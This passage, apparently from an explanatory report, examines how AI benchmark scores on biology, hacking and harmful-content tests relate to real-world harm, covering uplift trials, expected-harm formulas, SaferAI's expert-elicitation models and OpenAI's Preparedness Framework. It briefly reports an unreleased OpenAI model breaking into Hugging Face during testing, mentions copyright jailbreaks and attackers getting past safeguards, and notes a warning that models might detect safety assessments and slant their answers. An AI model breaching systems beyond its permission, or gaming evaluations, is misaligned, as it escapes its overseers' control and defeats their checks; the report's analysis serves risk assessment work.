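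Models overtook experts on this test early on. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. Current scores are higher. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for that model, against 21.6% for experts. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio left out questions the model refused, so the score reflects what the model knows. A member of the public facing the usual safeguards would get less help.

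These scores may not translate into practical help. Batalis points out that many people who couldn't name the capital of Laos could pick it from a list of four cities, but someone whose experiment has failed has no list of answers to choose from. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined how eight companies test for biological risk and found that models quickly reach the top of published benchmarks. It concluded that the implications for risk are uncertain, because the benchmarks leave out much of what makes real laboratory work difficult.

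### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the practical question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, chosen partly for their VCT scores and supplied without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

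Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for doing the work. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from. Before the trial, the researchers registered their main outcome as the number of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

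Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. If two more people with AI had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

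So the trial did not rule out an effect from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% without it, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059), though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated a 1.42-fold increase in the success rate on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect on such tasks is therefore unlikely, but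 a small negative one is still possible. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

The trial also differs from a real attack. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. These simplifications would make success easier in the trial than outside it. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, get better at using AI or already have training in biology. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

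### Why the scores and the results differed

One possible explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill that a chatbot can't teach. Consistent with this, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Another is that novices don't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, but a novice's question may be vague or leave out an important fact. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging participants to use it more might not have helped.

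*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers evidence for a third explanation, that the models gave bad advice. It re-examines the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method before doing any laboratory work. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, so most appeared to have failed during the laboratory work.

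The laboratory notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. By their final attempt, only 29 people had both the right materials and a method that could work. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. The 41% is an upper estimate of how easy the practical work was, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests that much of the difficulty lay in planning, where a better model could help.

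Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. This is a reasonable prediction, but better advice on old questions is still a kind of test result, and it would take another trial to see whether novices succeed more often.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when the work took place entirely on a computer. Novices answered questions from eight biology benchmarks, including the VCT, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had comparable expert results. The models in the study included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which participants in the laboratory trial could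 also use, so newer models can't explain the difference between the two studies.

The more likely explanation is that the studies defined success differently. A novice can raise a benchmark score by copying a correct answer, and the models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. The benchmark study was also small. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between AI and internet-only conditions, and another 47 did the coding tasks. The study is good evidence that novices can get expert-level answers from AI, but it doesn't show what they can do with those answers in a laboratory.

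Writing a plan for an experiment falls between answering questions and carrying the experiment out. Anthropic ran two trials of plan writing with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model, gives results for the virology trial. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for people without the model to 0.68 for those using a version that could carry out tasks as an agent. AI made the plans much better, but those written with Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

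Mythos Preview also scored higher on the VCT, at 57% against 48% for Opus 4.6. Two models are far too few to establish a relationship, but this is the kind of comparison researchers need to find out whether models with higher VCT scores help people more. The laboratory trial couldn't show this because participants could switch between models, and no one was given a weaker set for comparison.

METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on every new model. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas creating the VCT cost an estimated $0.4 million. The companies launched four leading models while the trial was running. METR accepts that its schedule would leave months between a release and the next trial. That delay may be tolerable if the developer can tighten a model's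 safeguards later, but not if it has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. If a model knows less than experts about why experiments fail, it probably can't replace their advice. METR notes that companies used to rely on low scores to help rule out biological risk. Models now outscore experts on most of these tests, but a high score shows only that the danger can't be dismissed on the grounds that the model lacks knowledge.

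### Hacking scores and practical effects

Claude Mythos Preview is a second case in which scores can be compared with effects. When Anthropic announced the model, it warned of a leap in hacking ability and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

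Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from three to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Some older ones could hardly distinguish Mythos Preview from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because both models scored close to the maximum.

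Finding unknown flaws is a separate skill, and Epoch AI had no suitable benchmark for it, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations reported. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview became available. But Anthropic had also offered participants up to $100 million in free use of its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, found only one minor flaw using Mythos Preview.

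The outcome data therefore show that more searching turned up more flaws, but not how much of the increase came from a better model. A fairer test would give an old and a new model the same budget and code. Epoch AI concluded that the new model was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advance in finding them was uncertain. It thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

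Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that early fears were "looking overstated" a month after release. A quiet month is weak evidence against the test results, because most criminals did not have the model and defenders were repairing their software. The same problem affects any test whose results people act on. If a company restricts a model because of a high score, and the restriction works, the harm never happens and the score looks like a false alarm. Any comparison of scores with outcomes has to account for how people responded to the scores.

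### Why counting can't validate predictions of rare harm

The more severe and unusual a harm is, the less we can conclude from not having seen it. By the rule of three, if three years pass without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as one a year. Ruling out a rate above one per 100 years would take about 300 years without an event. That calculation assumes the rate stays the same throughout, but AI companies replace their models within months.

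Comparing two models is no easier. Imagine that one has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe and another has a 2% chance. If both stayed in use for ten years, there would be a 74% chance that neither contributed to one. Their records would then be identical even though one was twice as dangerous. Researchers can compare crash-test ratings with road deaths because many people crash cars every year. There is no comparable record for AI-assisted pandemics.

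Testing more conversations helps, but even a large test can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one, yet a service that handled 10 million conversations a day would have one a day on average. They suggest deliberately testing more of the situations in which failures are likely, then correcting the results for this oversampling.

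Suppose such a failure happens only in one kind of conversation, which makes up one in every 1,000. The failure rate within that kind is then one in 10,000. A tester who simulated 100,000 of those conversations would expect ten failures, and could divide the observed rate by 1,000 to estimate the overall rate. This method works only if the tester knows which kind of conversation to simulate. If a new tool creates a danger that never arose in earlier conversations, a sample of those conversations will miss it, however large the sample is.

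Researchers can't count the final harm, so they have to count the steps that lead to it. This was useful in the laboratory trial, where only nine people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues also recorded how far everyone got through 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Someone who gets further is presumably closer to succeeding, although in this trial the extra progress did not lead to more completed projects.

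Intermediate outcomes can mislead in the same way benchmarks can. Batalis gives the example of a drug that kills cancer cells in a dish but fails in an animal because it never reaches the tumour. Similarly, AI might help novices with every step they practise in a laboratory while attackers still fail to obtain the materials.

Developers can also count attempts at misuse. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that scientists had used Claude in five cases for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Such cases show that people bring these requests to a real product, which no benchmark can show. But these are only the cases that Anthropic found and chose to describe, and research that could support a weapon may have an innocent purpose. A higher number next year could result from more misuse or better detection.

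Someone still has to judge how much an intermediate outcome changes the chance of the final harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked biology experts and forecasters with strong records to do this. They predicted that if a future trial found that AI increased laboratory success fivefold, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

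Nobody can check the estimate against a record of outbreaks, but forecasters' predictions about the trial can be compared with its results. Before they knew the results, experts and forecasters expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. After learning the results and seeing one another's estimates, the forecasters agreed more closely about biological risk, though they could all still be wrong in the same direction.

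## Can a benchmark score be converted into a risk estimate?

Researchers can convert a benchmark score into a risk estimate, but they have to get most of the inputs from other sources. They need to know how often people make each kind of harmful request and how much damage a harmful answer does. Published attempts have used public data or expert judgement for these inputs, and some of the choices involved change the result by a factor of ten or more.

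### The formula

For one system, in one use, over a set period, the expected harm is

expected harm = N × Σ (pₕ × vₕ × sₕ)

N is the number of requests, and Σ means adding up the results for every hazard *h*. For each hazard, *p* is its prevalence, *v* is the violation rate on real requests of that kind, and *s* is the severity, the average harm that one violating answer adds. For the marketplace assistant in the first section, the formula gives 10 million × 0.001 × 0.01 × $545 = $54,500 a year. A benchmark provides an estimate of *v*, but not of N, *p* or *s*.

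A risk estimate also has to include harmful answers to harmless requests. If the marketplace assistant gave a harmful answer to one in every 10,000 harmless requests, that would add about 1,000 harmful answers a year, ten times as many as the fraudsters get. A benchmark that contains only harmful prompts can't detect them.

The formula also treats each violating answer as adding the same average harm, however many there are. Yu and colleagues point out that twice as many failures on extremism could do far more than twice the harm, because some harms spread through society. Because the result is an average, it also does not distinguish many small losses from one large one.

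### When a lower violation rate means less harm

Some comparisons don't require any of the missing numbers. Suppose systems A and B would receive the same requests, and a violating answer of a given kind does the same harm whichever system gives it. The difference in expected harm is then

harm(B) − harm(A) = N × Σ pₕ × sₕ × (vₕ(B) − vₕ(A))

If A has the lower violation rate on every hazard, every bracket is positive. Prevalence and severity can't be negative, so no term in the sum can be negative. A therefore has the lower expected harm, however common or severe each hazard is, as long as at least one hazard both occurs and causes harm.

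This no longer works if A is better on some hazards and worse on others. In an example from the third section, system A fails on 1% of fraud prompts and 3% of medical prompts, while B fails on 3% and 1%, so both average 2%. A hazard's weight is its prevalence times its severity. If fraud has ten times the weight of medicine, A's expected harm is proportional to (10 × 1) + (1 × 3) = 13, and B's to (10 × 3) + (1 × 1) = 31, about 2.4 times as much.

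A buyer who knows nothing about prevalence or severity can still use the violation rates to work out a range for B's expected harm relative to A's. B's rate is three times A's on fraud and a third of A's on medicine, so B's expected harm must lie between a third of A's and three times A's, whatever the weights.

A system that is better on every hazard may not look that way in a test. Suppose A's true violation rate is 1.5% on each of AILuminate's 12 hazards and B's is 2%. With 1,000 independent prompts per hazard, A would have fewer violations than B on all 12 in only about one test in twenty, because B would usually tie or beat A on at least one by chance. Broad categories can also make a system look better where it is actually worse. It could have the lower violation rate for nonviolent crime as a whole but the higher rate for fraud, which may be the only nonviolent crime that matters to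 a marketplace.

### From refusal rates to exposure

Yu and colleagues offer two worked examples of the conversion. One estimates how often users would get harmful content from each of 20 models. It takes refusal rates on AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and prevalence from WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. The calculation is

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

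The table applies it to two of the models. The last two columns give the number of harmful requests answered per 10,000 requests of all kinds.

| Category | Prevalence in WildChat | Refusal rate, Claude 3 Opus | Refusal rate, Llama 3 8B | Answered, Claude 3 Opus | Answered, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 90.0% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 91.0% | 82.2% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
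| Sexual content | 5.93% | 68.8% | 80.2% | 185 | 117 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 82.8% | 79.3% | 14 | 16 |
| Total | | | | 200 | 137 |

Yu and colleagues use the results to show how much prevalence matters. The models refuse sexual and violent requests at broadly similar rates, but users would see sexual content about ten times as often as violent content because people ask for it much more.

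Their claim that the calculation preserves the ranking of the models is true within each category, since the calculation multiplies every model's failure rate by the same prevalence, but it isn't true of the totals. Claude 3 Opus refuses more often than Llama 3 8B in three of the four categories and on the benchmark overall (84% against 71%), but its estimated total is 46% higher because it refuses the most common kind of request less often.

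Weighting answers by severity could reverse the order again. If an answer about self-harm, hate or violence did more than about 15 times as much harm as an answer with sexual content, Claude 3 Opus would have the lower expected harm. The benchmark and the exposure estimate therefore rank the two models differently, and the ranking by expected harm depends on a judgement about severity that neither dataset contains.

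The calculation also assumes that models refuse real requests for sexual content as often as they refuse AIR 2024 prompts in that category. A language model wrote most of those prompts, with people reviewing them, and they represent uses that regulators or companies want to prevent. Real requests in the same category may be milder. If so, models would probably answer a larger share of them than of the benchmark prompts, but the answers would do less harm. The calculation also treats ambiguous responses as full compliance because they don't count as refusals, although AIR 2024 gives them half marks.

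Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and say they aren't aiming for precise estimates. A company could avoid the mismatch by measuring prevalence and violation rates on the same random sample of its own logs.

### The copyright estimate

The other worked example goes all the way to money. Yu and colleagues estimate what a chatbot company with 1,000 daily users might owe each year because people trick the chatbot into reproducing copyrighted text. They multiply five numbers, each rounded to a convenient power of ten:

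| Input | Evidence | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of copyright jailbreaks that work | 0.6% for GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench | 1 in 100 |
| Share of requests that are jailbreaks | 9,845 of 1,039,785 in WildChat | 1 in 100 |
| Share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit | 3,944 US lawsuits a year, against about 2 million takedown notices | 1 in 1,000 |
| Requests per year | 1,000 users making 10 requests a day | about 3.2 million |
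| Typical damages | $31,591, from 202 US awards | about $32,000 |

The product is about $10,000 a year. Rounding makes little difference here, since the unrounded figures give about $13,000.

One way to test such an estimate is to apply it to a larger company. The unrounded inputs imply 0.41 lawsuits a year for 1,000 daily users and about 4,100 for a chatbot with 10 million. That is more than the 3,944 copyright cases that Yu and colleagues count for the whole United States, so at least one input must be far too high for a company of that size.

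The share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit is a likely source of the error. Takedown notices are mostly demands to remove copied material from websites, where the copyright owner can find it. Owners can't normally see what a chatbot writes in a private conversation, so they are less likely to sue over it. The share of jailbreaks is doubtful too, because WildChat's jailbreaks cover every subject. Yu and colleagues note that this figure probably overstates the copyright risk, though it also leaves out people who ask for a copyrighted text without a jailbreak.

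The damages figure has the opposite problem. An expected loss requires the mean award, but $31,591 is a typical award, the middle of the distribution on a logarithmic scale. Awards vary so much that the two are very different. About 95% of a lognormal distribution with the reported spread would lie between $345 and $2.9 million. For such a distribution,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the awards, here about 2.26. The mean is therefore about 13 times the median, or roughly $400,000. With the rounded powers of ten it is 14 times. This correction alone would raise the estimate from about $10,000 a year to between $130,000 and $140,000.

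Yu and colleagues chose the typical award to show baseline exposure without letting rare, enormous awards dominate. But expected losses include those awards by definition. The awards also come only from cases that ended in damages, while the number of lawsuits includes cases that the copyright owner lost or dropped, so multiplying the two overstates the loss.

Even if the average were correct, few years would match it. At 0.41 lawsuits a year, the company would face none in about two years out of three, and a lawsuit in another year could cost far more than $10,000.

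Yu and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration and encourage others to substitute their own figures. It works well as an illustration because readers can see which number to dispute. But multiplying the inputs also multiplies their errors. If each of the five inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, and the errors were independent, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of about 12. If all five were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 243.

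### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in Paris, has developed a more detailed method that relies on experts where data is missing. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to criminals and governments that use AI for hacking. The method has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** The researchers combined types of attacker, target and attack, and dropped combinations that were unrealistic, duplicated others or would gain little from AI. Nine remained, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
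2. **Break each scenario into factors.** Annual damage is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × the probability that an attempt succeeds × the damage from each success. The researchers split the probability of success into stages, such as getting into a network and moving through it, using a public catalogue of hackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK.
3. **Estimate a baseline without AI.** They used police reports, data from security companies and past cases, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline.
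4. **Choose benchmarks as indicators.** They considered about two dozen and picked two. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws.
5. **Ask experts what the scores imply.** Each expert assumes that attackers have a model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty, and estimates each factor, with a lowest and highest plausible value.
6. **Combine the estimates by simulation.** The researchers turn every estimate into a probability distribution. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies them. Repeating this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible annual losses.

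In each draw, the computer uses only one expert's estimates, so that a pessimist's high figures stay together. If it mixed experts within a draw, high and low estimates would partly cancel, and the resulting range would understate how much the experts disagree.

Breaking an attack into stages shows how modest improvements can compound. Suppose an attack has ten stages, each with an 80% chance of success if the previous ones succeeded. The whole attack then succeeds 11% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 85%, the attack succeeds 20% of the time, which nearly doubles the expected damage.

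In this method, the benchmark only measures what a model can do, and experts judge how that relates to crime. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (deceiving people into giving access), which phishing depends on. The researchers still used both scores for the stages that involve it, assuming that skill at hacking gives some indication of skill at deception.

### How far experts disagree

An earlier pilot study shows how uncertain that connection is. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts about one stage of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group that has already tricked an employee tries to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at 25% without AI.

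The experts considered five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. Each expert wrote down an estimate, discussed it in one of two panels and then revised it.

With the models of the time, the experts put the chance at 30–35%. With a model that could solve the hardest tasks, they put it at 40–65%. The individual answers for the hardest task were further apart:

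| Group | Final estimates |
|---|---|
| A | 70%, 70%, 75% |
| B | 38%, 38% |

If nothing else about the attack changed, 38% would multiply the expected loss by 1.5 and 75% would multiply it by three.

Group A thought that a model able to solve such hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited technical skills. Group B thought that each puzzle was an isolated problem, while real malware development involves many connected ones. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had shown the need to focus less on the challenge's difficulty and more on whether it was "representative of a real network environment". Because the answers cluster by group, they are closer to two opinions than to five.

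Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind wouldn't settle the matter, because the experts disagreed about what solving them meant. They recommend tests that are closer to real attacks, including uplift studies. Only seven experts answered all the questions in the pilot, and each task took only 15 minutes. The researchers excluded two people's responses because they had misunderstood the question. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates with each task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

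### Results for nine kinds of cyber attack

The later study gave experts more time but covered only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to estimate the scenario's ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. The process took weeks or months.

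For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI models of October 2025 than without AI, and it rose most for amateur phishing. The estimates were higher still for a model that could reliably solve all the chosen benchmark tasks. No single factor explained most of the increase. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly made each attack more successful or more damaging.

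The estimate fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also attribute part of the fall to a statistical problem like the one in the copyright estimate. The baseline distributions had long tails, which raised their means. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the mean even if they thought AI had changed little.

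Both people and simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the people's on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compound, so the people's estimates of the total increase in risk were much larger, sometimes more than ten times as large. If the simulated experts' estimates were similarly low for the other eight scenarios, those results could also be too low, though nobody knows which group is right.

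Neither group was entirely consistent. The simulated experts sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable model, even though the instructions said it could do everything the weaker one could. One human expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. The human experts' average was higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of very high outcomes had a large effect on it.

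The risk models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's abilities and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimates by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which tests like Gray Swan's could help to measure. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and think the results are more useful for choosing which risks and defences to study first. The figures for "current" AI models describe those of October 2025.

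### Does probabilistic risk assessment suit AI?

SaferAI's method is a form of probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear power and aerospace. They list the ways a system could fail, estimate the probability of each step towards failure and combine the results. A 1975 study of US nuclear reactors was the first to do this on a large scale.

Probabilistic risk assessment works best when accidents result from parts that fail at random. Dobbe (2022), whose objection Yu and colleagues discuss, argues that it may be inappropriate for AI because AI failures come from complex interactions between people, organisations and technology. If so, an accurate failure rate for a model could give false assurance.

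Suppose the marketplace's assistant blocks 99% of fraudulent requests, and its human moderators catch 90% of the scams that result from the rest. Multiplying the two failure rates gives an estimate of one unstopped scam per 1,000 fraudulent requests. But if the moderators hear how good the assistant is and check fewer listings, they may catch only half. Five times as many scams would then get through, even though no component has broken. The original calculation leaves this out because it treats the moderators' performance as fixed.

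Yu and colleagues reply that complexity isn't unique to AI. Nuclear plants and airlines also depend on people and organisations, and engineers in those industries know that their risk estimates are approximate and incomplete. They use the estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk, then add safety margins and other kinds of analysis. One such method, system-theoretic process analysis, looks for hazards in the interactions between people and components, so it might have caught the problem with the moderators.

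This is a good defence of making estimates but a weaker one of relying on the totals. Nuclear engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail. There is no similar record for most steps in an AI-assisted attack, and both the models and the attackers keep changing.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, agree that the classical method fits AI poorly, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose system might fail. But they want to adapt the method. In one adaptation, by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors work through a system's abilities, knowledge and access in a fixed order so that they are less likely to overlook a hazard. They assign broad bands of risk instead of exact probabilities and record the assumptions behind each band.

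### What remains unsolved

Jackson and colleagues based their paper partly on a workshop with 22 experts. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, so they have an interest in the method's success, but they are frank about its problems.

**Missing scenarios.** No group can model every way that AI might contribute to harm. Workshop participants pointed out that many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds, which are still useful for finding the main dangers or comparing defences. A lower bound can support a claim that a risk is high, because adding the missing scenarios would only raise the estimate. Showing that a risk is low requires an upper bound, which none of the calculations in this section provides.

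Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, but an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of all attackers would succeed at each. If success at each step is independent of the others, about 3% of attackers complete the attack. If the same half succeed at every step, 50% do. SaferAI reduces this problem by asking experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. Describing the links between every pair of inputs would take much more work, since five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45.

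Few people understand both AI and the relevant kind of crime or weapon well enough to judge the risk. Good general forecasters might be able to replace them, but nobody has shown that this works for such technical questions. Simulated experts are cheap and fast, but using them means asking AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might detect that they are in a safety assessment and slant their answers.

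AI risk models are hard to validate because there are no past catastrophes to check them against. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing the parts of a model instead, for example by comparing the estimate for one step with the result of an uplift trial. Researchers can also vary each input to see how much the total changes. If doubling an input hardly changes the total, an error in that input matters little. However, this check doesn't establish that the model is accurate.

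Participants broadly agreed that the field will need several risk models. If models built on different assumptions give similar results, those results deserve more confidence. Even models with very different estimates of total risk may give the same result for which of two defences would reduce it more. Similar results justify more confidence only to the extent that the models don't share experts, benchmarks or crime statistics.

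### How risk levels can reverse an estimate

Even a good risk estimate can become misleading when someone converts it into a rating such as low, medium or high. Many organisations do this with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a rating. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

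A simple risk matrix might have two levels of likelihood and two of severity. An event is "likely" if its chance is at least 10% a year, and "major" if it would cost at least $1 million. The rating is high if the event is both likely and major, medium if it is only one of these, and low if it is neither.

| Event | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | $900,000 | $81,000 | Low |
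| B | 11% | $100,000 | $11,000 | Medium |

Event A has over seven times the expected loss of event B but gets the lower rating, because it falls just short of both thresholds. Very different risks can also share a rating. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million and a 9% chance of losing $1 billion are both rated "medium", though their expected losses are $1 and $90 million.

Cox found that risk matrices do worst when more severe events are less likely, and that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Harms from chatbots may well follow this pattern, since insults are common and help with a biological weapon is rare.

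The reversal happens because the matrix sorts likelihood and severity into levels before combining them. If an analyst calculates the expected loss first and then sorts the results, two unequal risks may end up in the same band, but the smaller one can't be ranked above the larger. The analyst still has to say how uncertain the estimate is. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the people and the simulated experts differed by more than a factor of ten in some of their estimates of the increase in risk. Even if each risk level covered a tenfold range, the scenario's label could depend on which group SaferAI asked.

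## How do AI companies and regulators turn test results into risk levels?

Large AI companies turn test results into risk levels mainly by judgement. They describe a dangerous ability in writing, test for it, add evidence from experts and decide whether the model has it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, usually classifies a system as "high-risk" because of what people use it for, whatever its test scores.

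### How OpenAI stopped calling its levels "risk"

In December 2023 OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a plan for avoiding catastrophes such as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the deaths of many people. The company promised a scorecard that would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would score every model twice, with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if the risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

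OpenAI defined these levels by what a model could do. A model posed a medium risk in hacking if, for instance, it let attackers do key tasks in less than half the time. The definition did not include how many attackers would use the model or how much damage they would do. OpenAI called its thresholds for medium, high and critical risk "speculative".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, has similar descriptions but calls them capability thresholds.

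| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high and critical risk | High and Critical capability |
| One way to reach the top level in hacking | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software, without human help | Do the same in many well-defended critical systems |
| Where OpenAI records the result | A scorecard of risk with and without safeguards | A Capabilities Report and a separate Safeguards Report |
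| Condition for release | Risk with safeguards is medium or lower | At High or above, safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

OpenAI says it wanted to clarify how capabilities, risks and safeguards are related, and that it dropped "low" and "medium" because it did not use them in its operations. More importantly, the new wording amounts to conceding that tests can show what a model is able to do, but a claim about risk also requires an account of how harm would happen and evidence about the safeguards.

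The wording also removes a possible false reassurance, because a model below the High threshold no longer gets a label such as "low risk". Such a model could still do a lot of damage, since OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A wave of AI-assisted fraud that cost $10 billion would not count as severe.

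The same capability level can carry different risks. OpenAI defines its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons by comparing the help a novice gets from a model with the tools available in 2021. But the risk added by releasing another model at that level depends on what people can already get elsewhere. OpenAI accounts for this when choosing safeguards. If a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor.

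The 2025 version still appears to be in force in December 2026, but OpenAI plans to change it. In May, OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Then one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. Soon afterwards, in August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company needed a broader approach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of the framework dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

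The new approach will include safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the company is still working on a framework for them.

### How a model became "Critical"

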